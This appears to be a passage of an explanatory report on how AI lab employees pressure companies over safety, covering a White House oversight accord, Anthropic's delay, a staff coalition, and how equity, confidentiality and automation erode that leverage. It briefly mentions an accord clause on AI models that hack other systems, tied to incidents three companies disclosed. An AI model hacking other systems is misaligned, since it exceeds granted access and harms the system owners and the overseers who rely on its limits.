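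Getting executives to agree was easier than getting binding limits. The White House accord commits the six companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor and a board committee for oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the accord's clause about models that hack other systems to incidents that three of the companies had disclosed. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) says the accord doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The staff had asked for slower development, but none of these four steps would make a company build more slowly.

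Employees may deserve some of the credit for the delay that Anthropic announced in November. They had been asking for a pause since September, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. However, nobody has shown publicly that employees changed his mind, and he had his own reasons for wanting a slower pace.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims to make this sort of pressure last. It began as an informal project, which Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced two days after Coxon's post. It could be more useful than another open letter if its members agree in advance on which broken promise would make them act and what they would do. So far, no company is publicly known to have changed a decision because of it.

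### Why staff may lose their leverage

An employee can put pressure on a lab by threatening to join a safer one. When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, Fortune (2024) suggested that a good safety record could become a hiring advantage. That gives companies a reason to behave better, but only while their staff can see a clear difference between them. Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, then decided that neither company was acting responsibly. A researcher who agrees with him can still leave for a university or an independent evaluator, but she will probably earn much less.

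Owning shares also weakens employees' threat to leave. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years first, and had presumably received their shares by then. If most people wait until they have been paid, their objections may come long after the decisions they object to. An employee with a large stake also has to consider how a public warning would affect the share price, particularly now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded.

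Confidentiality makes it hard for staff to show that pressure is needed. Turner said nothing to journalists during his campaign, even off the record, because he wanted to change Google from inside and be fair to people like Dean. His silence probably helped him get meetings, but it also let Google's leaders ignore his proposal without having to explain themselves to anyone outside the company.

Automation could eventually remove employees' leverage. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI to automate part of model development, and thezvi expects employees to lose influence over time. The loss may not be steady, because automation may strengthen some researchers' position for now. In August, OpenAI's research agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. If those agents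 need a particular researcher to direct them, the company loses 4.1 days of work for each day she refuses to come in. Once a colleague can easily take over her agents, or the agents can work without anyone directing them, her absence will have little effect on the company's work.
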